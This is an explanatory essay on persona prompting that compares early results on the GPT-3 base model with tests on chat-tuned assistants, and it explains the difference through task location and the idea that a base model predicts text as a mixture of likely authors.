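# Why Telling a Language Model It Is an Expert Helped Base Models but Seldom Helps Chat-Tuned Assistants

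## What is an expert persona prompt, and what is the puzzle?

An expert persona prompt is text that casts the writer or speaker as someone skilled in the field of a question, such as "You are an experienced tax lawyer." A user gives it to a language model along with the question. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a prompt is the text it starts from. The puzzle is that users of early models, which only continued text, found that expert framing improved the output, while controlled tests on later chat assistants find little or no gain in accuracy.

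In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) used an expert framing to get GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, to translate French. Instead of asking for a translation, they gave it a French phrase followed by "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:", and GPT-3 continued the text. They expected this to work because hardly anything except a good translation could plausibly come next, and the scores were well above those for OpenAI's own example-free prompt.

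Someone who types "You are a masterful French translator" into a present-day assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude hopes to get a better translation, since the assistant would translate the phrase anyway. Anthropic's *System prompts*, an earlier guide for users of Claude, encouraged that hope, saying the right role could turn a general assistant into "your virtual domain expert". Yet when *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on models tuned to follow instructions, none did significantly better than using no role.

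### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Developers collect a large amount of writing, hundreds of gigabytes for GPT-3, and split it into tokens, which are chunks of about four characters each. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then checks which token actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable after that text. Nobody has to label the correct answers, because they are already in the text.

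Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for users of its Gemini models, gives an example of next-word prediction. After "The dog jumped over the", a model might give "fence" a probability of 0.77, "ledge" 0.12 and "blanket" 0.03. Software picks one of these, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Generation consists only of repeating these steps. The procedure rewards whatever answer the original text contained, whether or not it was correct.

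Chat tuning is further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on example dialogues in which an assistant answers well, then on feedback from people or other software about which of its replies are better. The chat-tuned model still predicts the next token, but it now puts most of its probability on the kind of reply that the helpful, knowledgeable character in those dialogues would give. That character is called the assistant persona, and the model writes as that character by default.

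Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, credit the first stage with factual knowledge and basic reasoning, and the second with tone, formatting, the refusal of dangerous requests, and the ability to follow a persona prompt. The last item can't be quite right as stated, since expert framing also steered GPT-3, which had no chat tuning. It is probably fair for prompts like "You are a lawyer", which read as instructions.

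Companies that build chat products usually put their own default text, called the system prompt, before anything the user types. OpenAI's current general guide, *Prompt engineering*, calls much the same thing a developer message, which takes priority over what the user writes. Zheng and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "You are a helpful assistant" as a familiar example of a system prompt, and it is already a persona prompt. When researchers compare an expert persona with "no persona" on a chat-tuned model, they are really comparing it with the assistant persona, whether or not a system prompt states it.

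The difference between the two kinds of model is easiest to see with a single question, say, why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. Suppose a base model receives only the bare question. An answer could follow. So could nine more questions, if the text looks like the start of a quiz, or a blank line for a student to write on. (This is no fancy: Reynolds and McDonell found that GPT-3, given a French sentence to translate, would sometimes produce another French sentence, or a row of underscores.) So the user writes the beginning of a document in which an answer is the natural next thing:

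> A reader asked why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. Dr. Hall, a food chemist who has studied bread for thirty years, explained that

With a chat-tuned model, the user types only the question, and the software builds the document around it. The document contains the system message (perhaps "You are a food chemist") and then the user's question, each with markers showing where it begins and ends. Last comes a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The model is still completing an unfinished document, but chat tuning has already made an answer overwhelmingly likely at that point. The expert framing in the Dr. Hall version both called for an answer and suggested a good one, but here only the second function remains.

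### What counts as a persona, and what doesn't

A persona prompt, in the broad sense, is any text that tells the model who is speaking. Zheng and colleagues used the plainest form, "You are a/an" plus a role, followed by the question, and compared it with a no-persona baseline of the question alone. They also tried naming the listener ("You are talking to a fireman"), a different manipulation that people sometimes confuse with the first. Of their 162 roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. A role is an *expert* persona only if it fits the question, so a lawyer is an expert on a contract question but not on a chemistry one. Hu and colleagues wrote each of their personas at three lengths, from a minimal version to a full description, and found that the length mattered.

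Persona prompts are often combined with a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps that a model writes out before its answer, and the effects of the two need to be separated. Reynolds and McDonell explained early on why a chain of thought should help. A model that has to give its verdict in the first token has only a single pass of computation to reach it, but if it writes out its working first, it can use each step in the steps that follow. This benefit doesn't depend on the persona. But a persona prompt that happens to draw out longer working could raise accuracy for this reason alone, and a careless experimenter would credit the persona. Reasoning models change the comparison again, because developers train them to write a long chain of thought by default, with or without a persona. In Anthropic's newest models, users can't turn this reasoning off.

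### Three things a persona could change

A persona prompt could change whether the model attempts the task. GPT-3 sometimes responds to a French sentence with more French instead of a translation. A prompt that prevents this will raise the average score even if the translations the model does produce are no better.

An expert persona could change whether the answer is correct. Hu and colleagues report a case where a persona led to a wrong answer. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. With a math persona in front of the question, it counted nine outcomes that total less than 3, when there is only one. This single example shows that a persona can cause an error, but not how often that happens.

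Or the persona could change how the answer sounds. In another of their examples, the request was for an email asking a supervisor to comment on a financial report. Qwen, another open model, wrote two plain sentences. With a writing persona, it wrote a subject line, a courteous opening and a numbered list of points to comment on, and the score rose from 7 to 9 out of 10. The second email is arguably more useful, but it contains no knowledge that the first one lacked.

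In the puzzle, "helped" may mean any of these, and the usual measurements blur them in different ways. Reynolds and McDonell scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and reported the average over a large test set. A blank and a clumsy translation both lower that average. They noticed this problem and urged that benchmarks report scores with and without the cases where the model never attempted the task. Zheng and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from law to natural science, which measure correctness but almost nothing about style. A rating out of ten combines everything in one number. So someone who says that expert framing helped GPT-3 may not disagree with someone who says that it does nothing for a chat assistant.

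### What the model makers advise

The companies that sell these models have recommended role prompts for years, but the benefits they promise have changed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance*, one tactic in an earlier OpenAI guide was to give the chatbot a role that begins "You are an expert". Anthropic's earlier guide went further, describing role prompting as "the most powerful way to use system prompts". It listed "Enhanced accuracy" as the first benefit, with legal analysis and financial modeling as examples.

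The evidence there was two before-and-after examples, and they don't isolate the effect of the role. In the first, Claude reviews a software license and finds that it "seems standard". When the prompt makes Claude the General Counsel of a Fortune 500 company, Claude recommends rejecting the main terms. But the second prompt also includes the fact that the software is for the company's core data infrastructure, and a request for a professional opinion. A human lawyer would write a different memo after learning those things, even with the same job title. In the financial example, the prompt with a role also mentions investors who worry about how fast the company is spending. The "improved" prompt in Google's handout *Prompting best practices* has the same flaw, because it adds "Acting as a restaurant marketing expert" together with a narrower topic and a request for a bulleted list.

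Anthropic's current advice is more modest. *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still tells developers to set a role and says that even one sentence makes a difference, but the benefit it gives is that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone". The same page mentions accuracy a few paragraphs earlier, as a benefit of including worked examples in the prompt.

OpenAI's documentation is less uniform. The general guide recommends starting a developer message with an "Identity" section that covers the assistant's purpose, communication style and goals, and advises defining the agent's role for coding work. It still includes a sample prompt, written for GPT-5, that begins "You are a world class web developer". The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests one or two sentences on the model's function and job, and treats personality separately, as a way to control how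 the assistant sounds. The newest guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, covers writing style, finishing tasks and coding conventions, but gives no advice about expert roles.

The cloud version of Google's *Prompt design strategies* lists a persona as an optional part of a prompt and mentions its influence on style and tone. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may ignore other instructions in order to stay in its assigned persona. The cloud guide also says that flattery and emotional pressure improved the performance of first-generation models in some circumstances, but no longer help and often make results worse. This bears on the puzzle, although it doesn't concern personas.

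This isn't strong evidence about accuracy, because the guides don't include controlled tests. It does show that guides mostly still recommend assigning a role, but are less likely than before to promise better answers.

### Why the puzzle matters, and two ways to explain it

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns in its first stage of training to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Theories of this kind distinguish the simulator, the model that generates the text, from the simulacrum, the character whose words the text contains. If answers come from a simulated character, a more expert character should give more expert answers. GPT-3's users reported roughly this effect, but the tests on chat assistants do not find it.

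One explanation is that chat tuning favored correct and helpful replies, so the assistant's default character already draws on whatever the model knows, and telling it that it is an expert adds nothing. This explanation is largely consistent with the simulator idea.

The other explanation is that personas change style but not knowledge. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), which compared four prompting conditions on 1,140 questions, supports a similar view. Expert roles made answers look more expert and better structured, but also less readable and less direct, and the overall differences were small. This explanation is a bigger problem for the simulator idea, because it implies that the character would affect an answer's style but not its substance.

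Both explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. A chat-tuned model told that it is a ten-year-old should get more questions wrong if the persona changes what knowledge it uses, but about as many right as before, in a childish voice, if the persona changes only style. The explanations also differ on why expert prompts helped GPT-3. Under the first, naming an expert may have drawn better knowledge out of a base model that by default could write as anybody. Under the second, most of the early gain must have come from getting the model to attempt the task at all.

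## What did expert framing do for GPT-3?

The main measurement of expert framing on GPT-3 is one table in Reynolds and McDonell's February 2021 paper, which addressed a different question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, claimed that the model learns a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that the examples mostly showed the model which task the user wanted, and that a well-written prompt with no examples could do the same job. They tested two such prompts, the masterful translator and a simpler one that gave the label "French:" followed by the phrase, then the label "English:" on a new line.

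### The translation test

They ran both prompts on French sentences from WMT'14, a standard collection for testing translation software, and reran OpenAI's own prompt for comparison. They scored the results with BLEU, the measure of overlap with a human translation. To compute it, a program finds the fraction of words in the output that also occur in the human translation, then the same fraction for runs of two, three and four words. If p₁ to p₄ are those fractions,

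BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a penalty that falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the human version.

Suppose the human wrote "The cat is sleeping on the sofa" and the model writes "The cat sleeps on the sofa". The model's translation is fine, but only five of its six words match, along with three of its five word pairs, one of its four triples, and none of its runs of four. (BLEU pools these counts over the whole test set, so one zero doesn't ruin the score.) BLEU measures closeness to one person's phrasing, and a masterful translator might well stray from that phrasing more often than a dull one, so the test could have missed a real benefit of expertise.

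Babbage and Curie are two of the smaller GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to outside users. Reynolds and McDonell got these scores:

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompt, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's prompt, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain labels, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Plain labels, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Plain labels, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
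| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The masterful translator prompt beat OpenAI's prompt by 10.6 points on Babbage and 14.2 on Curie, and on both models it also beat OpenAI's prompt with ten examples. But the plain labels, which don't mention a translator, gained 7.6 points on Babbage and 14.6 on Curie. The expert wording therefore added 3 points on Babbage, a bit over a quarter of the gain, and on Curie the expert prompt scored 0.4 points lower than the labels.

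### Most of the gain came from finding the task

Reynolds and McDonell attribute the large gains to task location, meaning that the prompt shows the model which of its learned tasks the user wants without teaching it anything new. Their table supports this quite well. Once the plain labels had made the task clear, ten examples added only 0.6 points on Babbage and 0.1 on Curie, and a single example made the results worse. In the output, they found that GPT-3 was treating the example as an earlier part of the same story and mixing up its content with the sentence to translate.

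Reynolds and McDonell also noticed that failures under OpenAI's prompt were often "catastrophic", meaning that GPT-3 didn't attempt a translation. As a rough calculation, suppose Curie translated equally well under both prompts whenever it translated at all, and otherwise wrote text of ordinary length that matched nothing. If it failed this way on a fraction *f* of the sentences, all four fractions in the BLEU formula would be multiplied by 1 − *f*, and so would the score. Failure on about 44 percent of the sentences would then account for the whole drop from 33.3 to 18.7. The true share is unknown because Reynolds and McDonell looked only at the overall scores, but they predicted that without the catastrophic failures, OpenAI's prompt would score about as well with no examples as with 64.

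OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. Without examples, the full-size GPT-3 scored 21.2 on French to English translation, slightly below the 22.4 of a version less than a tenth its size. The larger model is unlikely to have known less French. With one example in the prompt, its score rose to 33.7, and one pair of sentences can't have taught it the language.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (2021). The researchers had GPT-3 translate sentences without any examples, then put those translations into a new prompt as examples. The French-to-English score rose from 25.49 to 31.75, although the examples contained no knowledge from outside the model. Another base model also strayed from the task when translating without examples. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that it failed mainly by running on too long or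 writing in the wrong language.

Examples can do more than help the model locate a task it already knows. Brown and colleagues also had GPT-3 restore words with random punctuation or spaces between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It got 8 percent right without examples and 67 percent with a hundred. They argued that such puzzles are too artificial to be common in the training text, so GPT-3 must have been learning them from the prompt. Translation is different because the model had to know both languages already.

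### How much credit does the expert deserve?

The only remaining evidence that expertise helped is the 3-point gain on Babbage, and it is weak. Reynolds and McDonell gave no estimate of error, and scores like these vary a lot from one team to the next. *Cedille* (2022), which introduced a French language model, tested Babbage and Curie on the same French-to-English task with a simple pattern that named the two languages. Babbage scored 24.56, close to the 23.5 that Reynolds and McDonell got with their labels, but Curie scored 27.15, about six points below their 33.3.

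Reynolds and McDonell couldn't reproduce OpenAI's results very well either. OpenAI had reported 31.6 with one example for the model they took to be Babbage, and their rerun gave 21.8. They suggest that OpenAI had since changed its service or had used settings it didn't publish. They also had to guess which models they were comparing, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the sizes of Babbage and Curie. Gaps between teams probably overstate the uncertainty within one team's table, where the settings stay the same, but they are still a reason to give little weight to a 3-point difference that appeared on only one of the two models.

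Even if the difference is real, the expert may not have caused it. The translator prompt differs from the plain labels in several ways at once. It introduces the French phrase with a full sentence, it mentions a translator, it calls the translator masterful, and it promises that the translation will be flawless. Separating these would have taken at least two more prompts:

- "The French translator translates the phrase into English:"
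- "The incompetent French translator clumsily translates the phrase into English:"

If the first had scored about 26.5 on Babbage, that would have shown that the praise had no effect. If the second had scored far below the first, that would have shown that GPT-3 was adjusting the quality of its translation to the character. Reynolds and McDonell ran neither, understandably, since they were asking whether examples are necessary.

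The test was also narrow. They tried only one task, "due to budget and time constraints", and the table leaves out Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, which they used for other demonstrations in the paper. They say that many of OpenAI's other weak prompts, particularly for question answering, were easy to improve, but they give no scores. The improvements they describe change the format to make the prompt read more like something a person would write, and none involves an expert.

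They don't give the expert a special role in their own explanation either. They present the plain labels and the masterful translator as two prompts that leave little room for anything but a translation. If they are right, both prompts work for the same reason and should get similar scores.

### Characters as shorthand

Reynolds and McDonell thought characters were useful in prompts because they can replace complicated instructions, a benefit that has little to do with accuracy. They call a well-known character or situation used this way a "memetic proxy". For example, someone who wants a moral question answered from a particular outlook could address the question to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand in the prompt instead of spending paragraphs describing that outlook.

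Their other example is a conversation between a teacher and a student. Suppose a user wants GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out the user's mistakes. Given those instructions directly, a base model might produce a comic dialogue in which one speaker keeps telling the other that he is wrong and gets more and more exasperated. People write such dialogues, and the instructions don't rule them out. A teacher-student conversation implies all three qualities at once, and Reynolds and McDonell expected GPT-3 to keep to them more reliably.

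This advice is plausible, but it is based on experience rather than a test. It also uses the character as a short way to describe behavior the model has already learned. People would ask for Gandhi to get his outlook, rather than to make GPT-3's answers more accurate.

A blogger called Lsusr had GPT-3 simulate Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and posted some replies without selecting the best ones. In the prompt, Lsusr explained that the real Yudkowsky was busy and thanked the simulated one for coming. In one run the simulated Yudkowsky answered, "Let's get this over with, then." In another he said he was busy but used to it. The manner is convincing enough, but we can't tell from small talk whether the character knows anything.

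Reynolds and McDonell's "Expert Generator" prompt lets GPT-3 choose the expert. It is a short story with gaps for the model to fill. The narrator types a question into a machine that can simulate anyone, dead or alive, real or fictional, and that picks the person most qualified to answer. GPT-3 first completes a sentence about what kind of person that must be, then names someone, and the narrator asks that person the question.

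In the printed example, the question is how humankind should ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, meaning that an AI with broadly human abilities does what people want. According to the story, the expert must have thought a lot about this problem. The machine in the story then displays the name "Elon Musk", which surprises the narrator, who expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. The example stops after the narrator repeats the question, so there is no answer to judge.

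My best guess at the mechanism would be fame, but one example can't establish it.

A name that appears often in writing about AI is a likely continuation of such a story, whether or not that person is the best one to ask.

### What other early users reported

Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. Reynolds and McDonell write that successful techniques had spread mainly through blogs and social media. They call Gwern Branwen's demonstrations of GPT-3 writing fiction, poetry and parodies the most comprehensive survey of its abilities. Such demonstrations show that GPT-3 can do something with a given prompt, but not what it would have done with a slightly different one.

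Arram Sabeti, another early user, did compare prompts, in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020). He made up a title and an author for a story and changed only the line above them. In one version, that line described an award-winning short story, and in another it described just a short story. In the third, the supposed writer asked readers to "plz enjoy" it, and the fourth named fanfiction.net, a site for amateur writers, as the source. He published the first five stories from each prompt, leaving out four outputs that weren't stories.

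The results were what Sabeti expected. In one of the "award winning" openings, islanders gather to look at a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In one of the fanfiction openings, children run home to tell their parents what they have found, and the parents call some scientists. He also saw more spelling and grammar mistakes in the fanfiction set.

This experiment is better than the translation test in one respect, because the first two prompts differ only in the quality they imply. But there were only five stories per prompt, and Sabeti judged them himself, knowing which prompt each came from. The sets also overlap in quality. One fanfiction opening, about a woman whose family thinks she is depressed, compares her nausea at some length to a wave hitting a sea wall and would fit in well enough among the award winners. Also, stories differ mostly in style, so even a large difference between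 the sets wouldn't show that an expert persona makes factual answers more accurate.

Sabeti also describes a prompt that does use a persona for factual questions. Kevin Lacker, another user, had found that GPT-3 would answer nonsense questions as if they made sense, stating for instance that the sun has one eye. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded with a prompt that introduced "a conversation between a human and a brilliant AI". The prompt said that the AI answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and it included two examples of nonsense questions. Sabeti added more examples and tried the prompt on 51 questions. GPT-3 rejected 14 of the 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of the 36 sensible ones.

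The details suggest that the examples in Sabeti's prompt mattered more than its description of the AI as brilliant. At first GPT-3 labeled "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense. Sabeti noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense questions, added two sensible ones, and got a correct answer. His count of 29 includes this repair. GPT-3 also rejected a question about how to spackle a wall, probably because it resembled "How do you sporkle a morgle?" in the examples. Sabeti described the AI as brilliant throughout, but GPT-3 still answered that he could walk to Mars. He never tried the prompt without the word "brilliant", so its contribution is unknown.

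Sabeti remarks that a failure by GPT-3 proves only that the prompt didn't work. That is a good rule for exploring what a model can do, but it encourages people to change a prompt until it succeeds and then stop. Someone who finds a successful expert prompt this way has no particular reason to test whether it works without the expert framing.

The belief that expert framing helped GPT-3 therefore rests on very little measurement. Only two comparisons tested it, both on the same task, and the expert prompt scored 3 points higher in one and 0.4 points lower in the other. The evidence is much stronger that GPT-3 needed prompts that made the task unmistakable, and an expert prompt was one way to do that. Chat-tuned models seldom need this help, so the contrast with them is smaller than it first appears. None of this shows that GPT-3 ignored expertise, because neither the translation test nor the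 anecdotes isolated its effect.

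## Why would naming the author change a base model's answers?

The next words in a document depend on who is writing it. After "The best cure for a cold is", a doctor, a grandmother and a vitamin salesman would each write something different. Training text often doesn't identify its writer, so a base model has to allow for all the possible writers to predict it well. Reynolds and McDonell compared GPT-3 to "a superposition of authors" rather than one person. If they are right, naming the author should change the answers by making some writers more likely than others.

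### The author mixture

The idea fits in one formula:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(author | prompt) × P(answer | author, prompt)

The left side is the probability that the model gives a certain answer after a certain prompt. P(author | prompt) is the weight on one author, which is how likely that author is to have written the prompt, judging by its text. The weights add up to 1. P(answer | author, prompt) is the probability that this author would then write that answer, as far as the model has learned what such people write. The Σ adds up the product of these two probabilities over every possible author.

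"Author" here loosely means a kind of writer producing a kind of document, such as a novelist or a teacher making a worksheet. When GPT-3 followed a French sentence with a row of underscores, it was assigning some probability to the author being a teacher who had left a blank for students to fill in.

The weight on each type of author follows Bayes' rule, so P(author | prompt) is proportional to P(author) × P(prompt | author). A type of author gets a high weight if such people wrote a lot of the training text and would be likely to write this prompt.

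This formula describes what an ideal predictor would do. Trained language models approximate it to some degree, although nobody programs it into them and they contain no list of authors. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula with "concept" in place of "author". In its example, the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". Many documents could contain the first line, but fewer could contain the first two, and a model that shifts its weights toward concepts that fit both will continue with "Polish". The paper proves that the weights settle on the right concept as examples accumulate, if the concepts are different enough and the model has learned its training text perfectly. The proof covers artificial text from a simple random process, which is much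 more orderly than real writing.

An expert's name can act only on the weights. The model's internal numbers stay fixed while it processes a prompt, so the name can't teach it any French or law. (A prompt can supply knowledge if it includes, say, the text of the relevant statute, but that is a different technique.)

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a translation earns 35 points and anything else earns 0. If half of the plausible continuations are translations, the average score is 0.5 × 35 = 17.5. A better prompt that raises the share to 90 percent brings the average to 31.5, although the model's ability to translate French hasn't changed. If the share is already 99 percent, the average is 34.65, and even a perfect prompt could add only 0.35 points. Chat-tuned models start near that share because their training has already put most of the probability on an author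 who answers.

This calculation covers only task location, not expertise. To include expertise, suppose half the translators are careful and score 40 points, and half are careless and score 30, so the average translation still scores 35. A prompt that raises the careful share to 90 percent raises that average to 39. If 99 percent of the answers are translations, the overall score rises from 34.65 to 38.61.

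So expert wording could help even after the task is clear. This requires that the model has learned to imitate careful and careless authors differently, and that the wording makes it more likely to write like a careful one. We can't tell from the GPT-3 translation scores whether either condition holds, because the plain labels did about as well as the prompt describing a masterful translator.

### Do base models keep track of skill?

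Chess is a convenient test case because players have ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models to predict the next character in the text of 16 million games from the website Lichess. The text contained only moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and not the players' ratings. But a weak player's next move differs from a strong player's, so estimating the players' skill would improve the models' predictions.

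Karvonen looked for such an estimate with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy on the larger model, compared with 69.3 percent on an untrained network of the same design.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Karvonen also intervened. He averaged the internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and called the difference a skill vector. He then added it to the larger model's activity, or subtracted it, during 5,000 games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. These were the win rates, with a draw counting as half a win:

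| Starting position | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard board | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

Games that open with twenty random moves look as if they were played by people who can't play chess, and the probe classified 99.4 percent of them as low-skill. The model then continued the game as such people might. Adding the skill vector recovered half of the lost win rate, so the model still had at least that much of its ability but wasn't using it. The strange positions may explain the other half. On the standard board, the same vector added less than 3 points. Karvonen suggests that the average rating in the training games, 1690, was already above what the model could manage, so imitating an even better player gained little, as in the 99 percent case.

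This is the clearest evidence I know of that a next-token predictor can track its authors' skill and play down to it.

The chess evidence bears only indirectly on persona prompts, though. A user can't type a skill vector into a prompt, and the model inferred skill from the moves, since chess notation doesn't record claims of expertise.

In programming, code in the prompt can be evidence of its author's skill. Codex is a set of GPT models that OpenAI trained further on public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap grew with model size. This would be expected if larger models are better at matching the quality of the preceding code, but larger models are also more capable,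 so their code has more room to get worse.

Codex had learned from programmers of all kinds. Chen and colleagues trained a related model to write descriptions of code, and it sometimes produced "I just found this function online". Another of its descriptions presented the code as someone else's incorrect solution.

Bugs can also lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to the author. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four other code models on half-written programs. When the given code was sound, the models' first attempts passed the tests on 41.1 to 54.9 percent of the problems. When it contained a potential bug, that fell to 0.5 to 3.1 percent, which is worse than the 3.9 to 9.3 percent they scored with no starting code at all. But completing these programs correctly requires detecting the bug and working around it, which is hard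 even for an author trying to write correct code. The paper suggests that the models may overlook the small change and continue a familiar pattern, or may fail to find a way around the bug. The Codex result is therefore only suggestive, while the chess result, which comes from a direct intervention, is much harder to explain without some estimate of skill.

These models are old and small by current standards. Recent ones can probably infer more about an author from a writing sample. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that they can identify an author from a single text, but that finding concerns the author's identity, not skill.

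### Bad authors lower accuracy more than good ones raise it

Factual questions are closer to what people want from an expert persona. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful on these questions but more truthful on ordinary trivia in the same format. The author mixture predicts this pattern, because a model that is better at predicting human writing is also better at predicting superstitions, and a question about broken mirrors suggests that a superstitious answer will follow.

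Lin and colleagues tried several prompts on the largest GPT-3 and judged the answers by hand:

| Prompt | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions with answers (the default) | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| The same, introduced as Professor Smith's answers | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| Answers by a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| A blog post by "Alex9137" | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| The question alone | 28.9% | 23.4% |

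In the first column, the professor prompt beats the default by 37.7 points. But the prompt also said that Professor Smith had instructions to research each answer carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Lin and colleagues count that reply as true because it asserts nothing false. The second column counts only true answers that also tell the reader something, and the professor's lead there is just 3.2 points. On that measure, the anonymous blogger prompt and no prompt at all both did slightly better than the professor.

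Even the 3.2 points may partly come from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They tested 437 of them on this same model with the default prompt and discarded any that it consistently got right. That puts the default prompt at a disadvantage against every other prompt, whether or not the other prompt mentions a professor.

The conspiracy theorist prompt, by contrast, made GPT-3 give false answers to questions it would otherwise have got right. The prompt consists of sample answers about secret cabals and healing crystals, and it cut the share of true and informative answers from 18.2 to 10.9 percent. GPT-3 gave informative answers about 98 percent of the time under both prompts, so declining to answer can't explain the fall.

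Training can also make a model more or less truthful. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that accurate writers share traits such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, so a model could learn a single "truthful persona" that covers many subjects. To test this, they trained a model called Alpaca on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others that the facts from training didn't help answer. Its share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent, but fell to 10 percent when they trained it on false answers instead. Training on ordinary question sets of the same size brought no improvement, so Alpaca hadn't just become better at answering questions.

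Alpaca had already been trained to follow instructions, so this isn't a test of a base model. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge a less interesting explanation for the gain. Many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so a model could improve by learning to say no. They therefore tried another 83 questions from a different collection of misconceptions. Training on true answers raised the score on these from 54.2 to 59.4 percent, well within the margin of error of about 11 points. Training on false answers lowered it to 30.7 percent.

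Downward shifts were thus larger than upward ones in all three cases: chess from the standard position, the TruthfulQA prompts, and the second set of misconceptions. One plausible reason is that an ordinary, competent-looking prompt already leads the model to imitate mostly authors who are about as good as it can manage, so the score has more room to fall than to rise. Another possibility is that the model recognizes bad authors more easily. None of these studies was designed to distinguish between the two explanations.

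### Choosing between answers the model already has

The mixture formula separates what each author would say from the choice of author. In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues found a similar separation inside a model. They trained small networks from scratch on made-up arithmetic, in which each line began with a symbol for the "agent" who wrote it. Every operation had two meanings, and the researchers arbitrarily labeled one true and the other false. An operation on 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true meaning (addition) and 1 under the false one (subtraction). Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80 percent of the time, and untruthful agents at most 20 percent.

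Some agents never appeared with one of the operations during training. When tested on those missing combinations, the network tended to give true answers for agents who had been truthful elsewhere and false answers for those who had not. This happened only if the training text contained a consistent group of truthful agents. If each agent was right about different things, the network had no general type to assign them to.

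Joshi and colleagues then used probes to look for the true and false answers inside the network just before it wrote one. The probes recovered the true answer at least 92 percent of the time and the false answer at least 79 percent of the time, whichever kind of agent was answering. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation succeeded at most 48 percent of the time. So the network seems to have computed both answers and then produced the one that fit the agent.

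If large base models work this way, an expert cue could improve accuracy without adding any knowledge, by selecting the better of two answers the model already has. But the toy setting makes this unusually easy, because every line started with the agent's symbol and the symbol was always correct. Real text rarely comes with such a label.

### Which labels does a model respond to?

Web addresses are about as close as real text gets to naming the author in front of every document. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained base models on web pages, each preceded by its site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org. They left the addresses out for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7 percent on ten question sets, compared with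 55.7 percent after standard training on the same amount of text.

They then put a suitable web address in front of the test questions. Some of these addresses were invented, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions. The standard model's score rose from 55.7 to 55.8 percent, a negligible change. The score of the model trained with addresses rose from 56.7 to 57.2 percent.

The effect was larger when they removed the worked examples from the prompt and compared two real sites, using the model that had trained with addresses:

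| Address before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 48.4% | 43.2% |
| www.factmonster.com, a trivia site | 60.9% | 52.4% | 45.7% |
| boards.4chan.org, an anonymous forum | 53.6% | 47.8% | 41.1% |

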